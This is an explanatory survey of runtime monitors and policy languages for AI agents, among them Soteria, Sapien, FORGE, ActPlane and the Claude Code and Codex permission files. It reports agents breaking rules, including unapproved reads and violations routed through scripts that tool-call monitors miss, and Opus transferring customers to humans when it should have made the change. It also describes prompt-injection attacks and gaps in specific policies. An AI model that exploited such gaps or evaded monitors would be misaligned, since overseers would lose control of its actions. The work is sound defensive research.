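Here $c' \prec c$ means that $c'$ comes before $c$. In He and colleagues' example, the model's plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked and cancels if this was within 24 hours. Dafny keeps a log of the calls on each path. On the path to cancellation, the log has no `NoFlown` call, so the rule fails and the model has to add the check.

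During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them. A monitor checks each call against the rules by searching the trajectory, without a solver. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can return to the plan for a permitted next step.

Planning also helps with rules about what the agent must do later, such as one that requires it to read back every file it writes. Dafny can check that every path through the plan includes this step, whereas the monitor can check for it only at the end of the task, too late to block anything.

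He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The retail and airline tasks came from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and 43 tasks came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. Soteria had no violations, while the best conformance of any other method was 93%. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation for two of the models:

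| Model | Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Retail | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Toolathlon | 2.3% | 0% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Retail | 46.5% | 37.7% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The gains with Opus on customer service are very large. He et al. found that without a plan, Opus often gathered all the necessary information and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. On Toolathlon, though, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks with no guard, ignoring violations, so it completed fewer tasks under Soteria's rules.

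Planning is expensive in conversations because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

It is less clear that verifying plans caused the improvement. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Verifying the plan raised success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4 mini and left it at 32% with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor, the last part, raised success from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. They didn't test the monitor without a plan or compare Soteria with Agent-C.

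The main results also come from one attempt per task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini, allowing only three revisions of each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

Soteria's perfect conformance has the same limitation as Agent-C's, and He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others while auditing their results. In one run without a guard, an agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues count this as a violation, but their published rule only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could upgrade the reservation, look it up again and cancel it without breaking the rule, as long as the customer hadn't flown yet. In Agent-C, a rule author could prevent this by negating `Seq`, so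 that no cancellation may follow a change to the same reservation. That would also block the cancellation when a customer had upgraded for an ordinary reason and then changed their mind.

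## Sapien and Datalog rules over what an agent has done and read

The shop and airline rules in Agent-C and Soteria come from a written company policy that is the same for every customer. A personal assistant has no such policy, and what it should be allowed to do changes with each task. It should not send money when its user asks for a summary of the inbox, but it has to when the user asks it to refund a friend. Tiffany and colleagues, at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released Sapien for such assistants in autumn 2026. In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for every request, and a monitor enforces it for that task only.

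Two members of the group, Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian, had proposed per-task policies in 2025 with a system called Conseca. One model can usefully restrict another because the policy writer reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an email can't reach it. It also writes one short document, whereas the agent makes dozens of choices in a row and can drift from its goal. Progent isolates its policy writer less strictly and lets it rewrite the rules after reading a tool's result.

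### Regular expressions over tool calls

A Sapien policy is a regular expression, but the pattern describes sequences of tool calls instead of text:

```
find_order . refund       find the order, then refund it
refund + exchange         one or the other
search_web*               any number of searches, or none
search_web+               at least one search
(find_order . refund) || (search_web . post_message)
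                          both jobs, with their steps interleaved
```

The monitor permits a call if the run so far, with this call added, could be the beginning of a sequence that matches the policy. The last operator, shuffle, keeps policies much shorter when the steps of different jobs can interleave. Two jobs of five steps each can interleave in 252 ways, and without shuffle the policy would have to cover them all with sequences and choices.

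A policy can also restrict a call's arguments, either to a fixed value or with a predicate written in Python. The sign `@` stores a call and its result under a name that later predicates can use. For the request to refund the person who sent money last week, a policy could be (the example is not one of Tiffany and colleagues' own):

```
list_transactions@seen
  . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
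               amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))
```

```python
def is_sender(value):
    return any(t.sender == value
               for t in seen.result if in_last_week(t))
```

`is_amount` does the same for the amount. The agent therefore can't pay a stranger, invent an amount, or pay anyone before it has read the transactions.

But each predicate receives the value of only one argument. Suppose a friend sent 500 dollars last week and an attacker sent one cent. A transfer of 500 dollars to the attacker passes both the recipient test and the amount test, because the attacker is a sender and 500 is an amount on the list. Testing the recipient and amount together would prevent this, but the published grammar doesn't allow it.

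### Filling in the policy later

Some requests reveal almost nothing about the actions they need. One of Tiffany and colleagues' examples is a request to do the tasks on a to-do list at a web address. The first policy permits a single call, to fetch the page, and then has a hole:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

Once the page arrives, the agent calls a special tool to fill the hole. The function `gen_todo` turns the page's text into an instruction, and the policy writer produces a further policy from that instruction. If the tasks on the list are to forward an invoice to accounting and email Alice a summary of some notes, the further policy permits one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed recipient.

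This lets text from the web reach the policy writer after all. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user has delegated the task to the page, as if its text were part of the request. An attacker who can edit the list can simply add a task, without needing prompt injection. This argument is convincing for a private list, but less so for a shared document or an email thread, where the user may trust only some of the people who wrote the text.

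Other conditions cannot be checked in code, such as whether the email to Alice faithfully summarises the notes. For these, a predicate can call `verify_with_ai`, which asks a model a yes-or-no question and shows it only the two texts to compare. Planted text in the notes might fool this model too, but the damage is limited because the agent can still send only one email, and only to Alice.

### Two emails in one inbox

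Sapien enforces a policy by translating it into a nondeterministic finite automaton, which consists of states and permitted moves between them and can be in several states at once. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate this with a request to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob. For each job, the agent searches the inbox and then acts, and it may interleave the two jobs.

Let $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ stand for the progress of the invoice job, and $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the progress of the reply. The variable `inv` holds the search result for the invoice, and `bob` holds the one for Bob's question. The monitor tracks every combination of states and variables that fits the calls so far:

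| Call | Combinations that remain possible |
|---|---|
| (start) | $L_0, R_0$, nothing stored |
| Search for "Bob" (result $c_1$) | $L_1, R_0$ with `inv` $= c_1$; or $L_0, R_1$ with `bob` $= c_1$ |
| Search for "Acme" (result $c_2$) | $L_1, R_1$ with `inv` $= c_1$, `bob` $= c_2$; or $L_1, R_1$ with `inv` $= c_2$, `bob` $= c_1$ |
| Forward message 9 | $L_2, R_1$ with `inv` $= c_2$, `bob` $= c_1$ |
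| Reply to message 7 | $L_2, R_2$ with `inv` $= c_2$, `bob` $= c_1$ |

The policy doesn't restrict search terms, because the agent might have typed "invoice" or "question" instead. The monitor therefore keeps both readings, even though a person would easily see that the first search belongs to the reply. When the agent forwards message 9, `is_acme_invoice` holds only if `inv` contains the second search, so the monitor discards the other reading. The reply must then answer a message from the first search.

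Keeping every reading open could take a lot of computation. If $n$ jobs each begin with the same search, $n$ searches can be matched to the jobs in $n!$ ways, which is 120 for five jobs. The policy in this example would also refuse a third search, so an agent whose first attempt found nothing would be stuck. A practical policy would allow repeated searches, and the variable would then hold a list of all their results.

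If the monitor refuses a call, it tells the agent which argument failed and shows the predicate's code. The agent also has the whole policy in its context from the start, to help it plan.

### Assuming that the attacker controls the agent

An ordinary AgentDojo score depends on both the policy and how well the model resists planted text. To measure the policy alone, Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose any call. They then ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

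They also make the other models untrustworthy. The attacker gets the answer they want to every yes-or-no question, and any hole filled from text the attacker controls permits every tool. Only the first policy and the holes filled from clean text count as sound.

They took 949 attacks from AgentDojo by pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks that often take dozens of steps. It gives the agent files, a command line and 32 applications, such as GitHub and Notion, with over 600 tools in total. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so they wrote 212 attacks. In one, the attacker tries to get a rejected job candidate described as a "strong hire" in a summary of interviews.

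For each attack, they first checked whether the policy forbids a tool the attack needs. If not, they replayed AgentDojo's own solution to the attack, where there was one, and had Gemini 3.8 Flash search for a sequence the policy would permit. They judged the remaining cases by hand. A search can miss an attack, so these figures are estimates rather than proofs.

The comparison is with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task, as in Conseca. The table gives the share of attacks ruled out:

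| Model | Tests | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | AgentDojo | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AgentDojo | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | AgentDojo | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | AgentDojo | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Toolathlon, all tasks | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 30.0% | 62.5% |
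| Claude Opus 5 | Toolathlon, 20 tasks | 22.5% | 85.0% |

An allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool unrelated to the user's task. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues aimed the attacks at the tools and data that the task uses, so an allowlist helps much less. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien lets through about half as many attacks as the allowlist on both benchmarks, although the improvement looks very different on the two. The differences between models on the 20-task set are less reliable because each model faced only 40 attacks there, and the gap between Opus and Sonnet is nine attacks.

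### Lost tasks and waiting time

On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On the full Toolathlon set, the success rate with Sapien was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. In the 20-task tests, the four models together completed 43 of 80 tasks with Sapien and 45 without it.

The policy writer can't see the data, and some of its guesses were wrong. One predicate required the hotel name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Agents recovered well from such mistakes on Toolathlon, getting past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a permitted one, because the refused call would usually have made the change the user wanted and the agent had no other way to make it.

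A more detailed policy can also permit more. In one task, an agent had to work through a to-do list sent by email. The allowlist's author withheld the email tool because they considered it too dangerous, so the task failed when the list asked for a reply. Sapien left part of its policy open and later permitted email only to the list's sender.

Sapien's main drawback is that it slows agents down. A check runs in ordinary code and takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy for a Toolathlon task took 148 seconds on average with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 28 for an allowlist. Whole tasks took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. Agents with a Sapien policy needed fewer steps, which offset some of the delay. The slowdown is proportionally larger for short tasks, and few people would wait an extra minute for an assistant to add a calendar entry. AgentDojo tasks averaged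 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, depending on the model, and 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien.

### Attacks that get through

Most of the attacks that still succeed, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, work through the content the agent writes. In the altered interview summary, for example, the agent writes the right file with the right tool, and only the words are false. This group also includes attacks on tasks that the user delegated to untrusted text. Because Tiffany and colleagues assume that `verify_with_ai` always fails, some of these attacks might not succeed in practice.

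Other attacks succeed because the model wrote a loose policy, although the language could express a stricter one. These make up 16% of the remaining attacks on Toolathlon, often because the policy named a folder instead of the exact file. On AgentDojo the share is only 1.8%. In one of those cases, the model misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool descriptions would have caught the mistake, and Cedar's validator does this kind of check.

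The last 16% of AgentDojo's remaining attacks use read-only tools. The policy writer tends to leave these tools unrestricted so that the agent can explore, and one attacker goal is just to make the agent visit a web page.

Even a correct policy can allow the wrong action when the request is vague. If the inbox contains messages from two people called Bob and the user asks the agent to reply to Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either. The AgentSpec rule about transfers to Bob handled this ambiguity better because its author had specified which Bob was family.

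### Datalog and the graph of causes

A Sapien policy can specify who receives an email. It is harder to enforce a rule such as "no outsider may receive anything the agent learned from a secret file", because the information may pass through several results, messages and even other agents before it reaches an outsider. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that records what may have influenced what.

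The record is a graph. Its points are events, such as messages, tool calls and results, and an arrow links each event to later ones that may depend on it. Rules about the graph are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog program contains facts, which are simple statements like "event 5 is sensitive", and rules for deriving further facts. In a rule, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". With the variables renamed, the rules against leaking secrets are:

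```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or if it depends on a tainted event. This definition is recursive, so the same two lines cover a chain of influence of any length.

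In Palumbo and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company. The document, event $v_3$, contains planted instructions to send internal data to the attacker. The agent then asks for a confidential file ($v_4$), receives its contents ($v_5$) and proposes an email to an outside address ($v_6$). With only the direct links written out, the facts are:

```
UntrustedInput(v3).   SensitiveInput(v5).   ExternalSend(v6).
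DependsOn(v4, v3).    DependsOn(v5, v4).    DependsOn(v6, v5).
```

The first rule makes $v_3$ tainted. The second rule then applies three times, and the rules about secrets work in the same way from $v_5$:

$$\text{Tainted}(v_3) \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(v_4) \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(v_5) \Rightarrow \text{Tainted}(v_6)$$

$$\text{HasSecret}(v_5) \Rightarrow \text{HasSecret}(v_6)$$

All three conditions of the last rule now hold for $v_6$, so Datalog derives `Deny(v6)` and the monitor blocks the email. If the agent had never opened the confidential file, the email would be tainted but contain no secret, and the monitor would allow it.

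FORGE has no access to the model's internal workings, so its graph treats each message the model writes as depending on everything in the model's context. Once an agent has read both the document and the file, it can't email any outsider, even if the email uses nothing from either. With a single agent, the graph therefore adds little to a plain list of earlier events. It is more useful with several agents, because confidential data one agent has read doesn't restrict another's emails until some message links them.

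Rules can also use "not", as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. Palumbo and colleagues use this to control when a coding agent may publish its changes. The monitor blocks `git push` if any edit lacks a later passing security scan. Scanning before editing doesn't satisfy the rule, because the scan would then not depend on the edit. However, the printed rule, taken literally, accepts any scan result that contains the text "PASS", including a warning about a visible "PASSWORD".

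### FORGE in tests

Palumbo and colleagues first tried the leak rules on a small agent based on GPT-4.1 mini. The planted text caused a leak in all five trials when only the prompt forbade leaks, and in none of the five trials with FORGE. The agent still completed its harmless task in every trial with FORGE.

A test with five cooperating agents makes better use of the graph. The agents look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge whether a type of drug causes some outcome, and each new session needs a supervisor's approval before it reads a label. Without the monitor, agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 trials. FORGE prevented all unapproved reads, and the answers were correct in all 15 trials with or without it.

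For customer service, they translated the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into Datalog and ran each task four times with three models. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 63% to 77.5% on airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.5 points.

These scores don't measure obedience to the policy very well. In 17 of the unguarded retail trials, the agent looked up products before identifying the customer, yet 13 of those trials still got full marks. On the airline tasks, the policy requires the customer's consent before any change. FORGE looks for consent in the customer's own messages, which is safer than letting the model record it, as Agent-C does, but it accepts any earlier "yes" in the conversation, even one about a different reservation.

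On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies, both enforced by FORGE. The stricter one comes from an earlier system, FIDES, and blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. Their own policy looks at where each argument came from. It permits a payment after the agent has read an untrusted email, for instance, if the recipient's account was in the user's request. The agent was GPT-4o, and all four set-ups in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of results:

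| Added defence | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Have a model choose the tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules on each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Checking each argument nearly doubles the number of tasks the agent completes, with about the same security. Compared with the plain list of tools, however, it prevents only a further 2.2% of attacks and lowers utility by 11 points. AgentDojo also counts some attacks that FORGE blocked as successful. Excluding those, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and in all of them the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which is not a tool call. The figures aren't comparable with Sapien's, because this model is much older and nobody assumed that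 the attacker controlled it.

If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request doesn't name the file, so FORGE works out from the file listing which one is largest. An early version of the argument rule accepted a file if any listing in the conversation showed it as the largest, so after the right deletion, the agent could list the files again and delete the new largest one. The final version refuses if any listing shows a different file as the largest.

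With 32 agents running at once, the monitor made half of its decisions in less than 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the agent's program.

### Facts that are only probable

A FORGE rule can call a classifier or a language model, for example to decide whether a message mentions a confidential project. The answers are often uncertain, but Datalog needs definite facts. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, show that a monitor can make the wrong decision if it rounds each answer to true or false. Suppose an agent's request to an outside service depends on two messages, and a classifier gives one a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the other 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless and allows the request. But if the two probabilities are independent, the probability that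 at least one message is confidential is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$, or about 0.59.

The monitor keeps the probabilities and uses them to calculate a probability for the final answer. In the main example, an agent removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the removal fails, or if B is sensitive.

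Assuming independence, the first case has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the total is

$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272$$

But the events may be connected. The removal tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that file A contains. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case over all possible connections. Two events can both occur with a probability as high as the smaller of their two probabilities, and at least one of them can occur with a probability as high as their sum (up to 1). This gives

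$$\min(0.9,\, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3$$

A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email, while one that assumes independence would send it.

When the same fact affects the answer by several routes, calculating the exact worst case involves every combination of true and false facts, and each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that considers facts only in pairs. They prove that it never underestimates the worst-case risk, though it may overestimate it and block too much.

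They tested it on 197 command-line tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from another benchmark, ATBench. On Intercode, with a risk limit of 50%, the approximation blocked exactly the runs whose true worst-case risk was over the limit. Assuming independence and rounding each fact separately each caught only 70% of those runs. Decisions took an average of 0.2 seconds on Intercode and 0.3 seconds on ATBench.

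These results show that the approximation is accurate, but not that it prevents more leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and compared each decision with the calculated worst case, since no real data could leak. They left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules in total because the exact calculation was too slow for those tasks.

Long runs are a more basic problem because the worst-case risks add up. If an agent combines ten files that each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, so the monitor would block it at any limit. The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the classifiers fail, but they can try to do so through prompt injection if a classifier is built on a language model.

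### Rules for an organisation and rules for a task

Palumbo and colleagues deliberately kept FORGE's rules the same from task to task. They point out that a policy written by a model for a single request, as in Conseca, is not guaranteed to match what the user meant. Tiffany and colleagues object that fixed rules for a general assistant must either permit transfers, which allows theft, or forbid them, which blocks legitimate refunds.

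FORGE's policy for AgentDojo partly answers this objection, because a fixed rule can refer to the user's request. For example, it can require that the user asked for a payment and named the recipient. This is harder when the user describes the target indirectly. FORGE can find the largest file only because someone wrote a rule for "largest". In one travel task, the user wanted a highly rated hotel below a certain price, and no rule covered the rating or the price. In a few runs without the repeated request, planted text got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris, and FORGE allowed it. Sapien's policy writer could have put the price limit into a predicate for that request.

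An advantage of fixed rules is that people can review and test them before relying on them, and Palumbo and colleagues' own experiment suggests that they should. The researchers had a model translate the airline's policy into Datalog five times and tried each version on three new tasks. Two versions did as well as the hand-written rules. Another failed one of the tasks in all five attempts because its rules added conditions that aren't in the policy, such as requiring a reason for every cancellation. The example runs used to check the translations didn't reveal the mistake because they included no cancellation that the airline should have allowed. A developer can correct such a rule once for all customers. With Sapien, a similar mistake affects only one task, but nobody is likely to see it before the agent starts work.

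The choice also depends on whether the person making the request is trustworthy. Sapien doesn't check whether a request is legitimate, which is reasonable when people use an assistant on their own accounts. But a shop's customer might ask to cancel a stranger's order, and a policy derived from that request would permit it. The shop needs rules that no customer can change. An employee's assistant may well need both kinds of rules, with the company's overriding those a model writes for the task.

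## Rules for coding agents in settings files and the operating system

A Sapien policy can limit a payment because the payment tool takes the recipient and the amount as separate arguments. But a coding agent does much of its work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands, and a shell tool's main argument is a line of text. Developers already write rules about that text in their coding agents' settings files.

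### Permission files in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule consists of a tool's name and usually a pattern in brackets. A project's settings could contain:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Bash(git commit *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and an asterisk stands for any text. With these rules, the agent can run the project's own scripts and record changes in Git, a version-control program, without asking. It has to ask before running `git clean`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track. It can't run `git push`, which sends the changes to a shared server.

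According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule, just as a Cedar permit policy can't override a forbid policy. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the command and the permission mode. In manual mode the user has to approve most shell commands, while in auto mode Anthropic's judge reviews them.

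When one line combines several commands, Claude Code runs it without asking only if it can allow every command, and it blocks the whole line if any command is forbidden. Rules can come from the user, the project or the company, and a deny rule from any of them overrides an allow rule from another. A downloaded project's allow rules take effect only after the user marks its folder as trusted, but its deny rules don't require this. However, an extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, except, by default, on computers with company-managed settings or a company login.

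OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which the company still calls experimental. Codex normally runs commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. The rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox. For example:

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "prompt",
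    justification = "Pushing publishes the code.",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git pull"],
)
```

Codex compares each rule's pattern with the first words of the command. The rule's decision can be `allow`, `prompt` (ask the user) or `forbidden`, and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. It splits a simple chain of commands and checks each one, but treats a more complex script as a single command.

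The last two lines of the rule are tests that Codex runs when it loads the file, so an author can find a mistake before the rule takes effect. These tests are a much weaker check than the solver's analysis of a Cedar policy, because they cover only the commands the author thought of.

### What the text of a command leaves out

The command `npm test` runs whatever a project has defined as its tests, so it can do different things in different projects. A command can also start a program that starts others, and their effects may depend on files the rule's author has never read. Reading the programs helps only partly, because by Rice's theorem no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will do something such as delete a certain file. The AgentSpec rules for Python code had the same difficulty.

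Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a shell rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". File rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not programs that open files themselves. For those programs, Anthropic recommends its sandbox, which the operating system enforces on shell commands and every process they start. According to a lecture at UT Austin, this sandbox is off by default, which leaves many users with only the permission rules.

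A sandbox can keep all of these processes out of a folder, but it can't make an agent run the tests before committing a change. When it blocks an action, it also tends to return only an error code, such as "operation not permitted", without telling the model what to do instead.

### What developers ask of their agents

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe a monitor inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, that can enforce such rules on Linux. They first studied what developers want to enforce. Many projects include a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` with instructions for coding agents. In 64 popular projects, these files contained 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required, forbade or set conditions on an action:

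| What a monitor would have to check | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events and their order, or a flow of data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

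ActPlane is designed for the last two groups, which contain 607 statements, or 45% of the total. Language models classified the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

Leaving out the first group, only 26% of these instructions specify every command and path a monitor would need to enforce them. Another 64% depend on the project, since "all the tests" means different commands in different projects, and 9% depend on the current task, for example on whether the user has approved something. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent should write the rules, because it has already read the project and the request.

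### A commit that has to wait for the tests

An ActPlane rule names a source, an operation and an effect. It can also include a condition on earlier events and a reason to show the agent. This one is adapted from one of Zheng and colleagues' examples:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "src/**"
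  because "Run pytest, then commit again."
```

The first line attaches the label `AGENT` to any process that runs `claude`. The rule blocks such a process from committing unless `pytest`, a program that runs tests, has succeeded (exit code 0) since the last change to a file in `src`.

Suppose the agent edits a file in `src` and then runs a script that commits the change. The agent starts a shell, the shell starts the script and the script starts Git. Each new process inherits its parent's labels, so Git has the `AGENT` label too. Because no test has succeeded since the edit, the kernel ends the Git process. Once the tests pass, the same script can commit until the next edit, after which another test is needed. A rule about the agent's tool calls could have checked only the script's name.

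Labels also follow data. If information may have passed from $x$ to $y$, where each can be a process, a file or a network address, ActPlane updates the labels of $y$:

$$L(y) \leftarrow L(y) \cup L(x)$$

A process that reads a file of passwords therefore acquires that file's label, and a rule can then stop it from contacting an outside server. As with FORGE, such a rule can also block messages unrelated to the passwords.

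A compiler turns the rules into compact tables, and a fixed eBPF program checks every relevant event against them. eBPF is a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. No language model takes part in the decision. The program stores each set of labels as 64 bits, so it can combine two sets in a single operation.

The rule's author can choose from three effects. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, `kill` ends the process just afterwards, and `notify` only sends the agent a message. According to ActPlane's documentation, `block` requires a particular Linux security module to be active. Without that module, ActPlane can't prevent a deletion and can only end the process that has just deleted something.

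### Rules the agent can't remove

An agent that writes its own rules could also write weak ones. ActPlane therefore separates the rules that somebody loaded before the agent started from those the agent adds later. Each agent's processes form a domain $D$, whose policy combines the rules of its parent domain with its own:

$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) \cup \text{local}(D)$$

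A company might forbid all agents from deleting customer data. During a task, an agent could add a rule that its helper may write only in the `docs` folder. This rule applies to the helper and everything it starts, but not to other agents on the machine. A checker in the kernel rejects any added rule that would remove or weaken an inherited one, including by creating a label that satisfies the inherited rule's `unless` part. Zheng and colleagues leave to future work wider support for adding conditions such as `after` during a run.

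An attacker who controls the agent can't remove the company's rule but can stop the agent from writing rules of its own, so the agent's rules protect only against honest mistakes. A model can also write company rules, because ActPlane gives higher authority to any rule loaded before the agent starts.

When a rule fires, the kernel reports the rule's number. A program outside the kernel looks up the rule's text after `because`, and the harness passes that text to the model. In the example, the agent learns that it has to run `pytest` first and can then do so and try again.

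### ActPlane's tests

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate all 607 enforceable instructions. Every translation compiled, though two needed a second attempt, and the average cost was under three cents. The next experiment suggests that many of the compiled rules were still wrong.

For that experiment, they took 38 of the instructions and had a model prepare five simulated coding sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the instruction, sometimes narrowly. In the other three, the agent broke it directly through a tool call, through a script, or through a program that looked harmless. They then let an agent continue each session under different monitors. A violation counted as resolved if the monitor caught it and the agent moved towards compliance. These are the results with Qwen3.6-27B as the agent:

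| Monitor | Violations resolved (of 114) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

All the monitors did about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came from the other two kinds, which made up two thirds of the violations by design, so its overall lead is weak evidence of how much it would help in ordinary use. The results do show that tool-call monitors miss almost all violations in which the forbidden effect happens inside an apparently harmless program.

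ActPlane still raised a false alarm in nearly a quarter of the compliant sessions, mostly because the model translated the instruction too broadly. Other translations were too narrow. The model was then given evidence of the 28 unresolved violations and revised its rules once, after which ActPlane resolved 26 of them. The revised rules were tested on the same sessions, so the result shows that the language can express the right rules, but not that a model would find them for a new case.

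The explanations seem to matter a great deal. ActPlane detected nearly as many violations without them, but the share of detections after which the agent complied fell from 98% to 31%. The scoring may exaggerate this difference, because two thirds of the effects in the translated rules were `notify`, which does nothing if the agent gets no message. That would also explain why false alarms almost disappeared without explanations. Zheng and colleagues treat the version without explanations as a stand-in for a sandbox, but they didn't test the sandboxes that developers already use, which could enforce many of the simpler rules.

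ActPlane was also tested on OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that ask for something harmful, such as leaking passwords. A model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it. The test favoured ActPlane because the description often named the harmful action, whereas a prompt injection would appear only during the run.

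On coding tasks from the OctoBench benchmark, ActPlane raised the score for fulfilling the user's request by 9.9 points and the score for compliance by 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues selected the 21 of 217 tasks that included something ActPlane could enforce, so these gains don't apply to the whole benchmark.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane made replaying a coding agent's actions take 1.9% longer and building the Linux kernel, a much heavier load, take 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements.

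### VIGIL and the written requirements of skills

ActPlane's study covered instructions for a whole project. Agents also use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task, often written by another company. A skill may contain strict requirements, but usually nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these requirements into checks on the agent's trajectory.

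In the paper's main example, an agent must find moving objects in dashboard-camera video. It estimates the camera's motion, $M$, and uses it to separate moving objects from the background. One requirement is that the agent validate intermediate results before using them. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final file but not $M$. Each call looked normal on its own, but the final result depended on an unchecked estimate.

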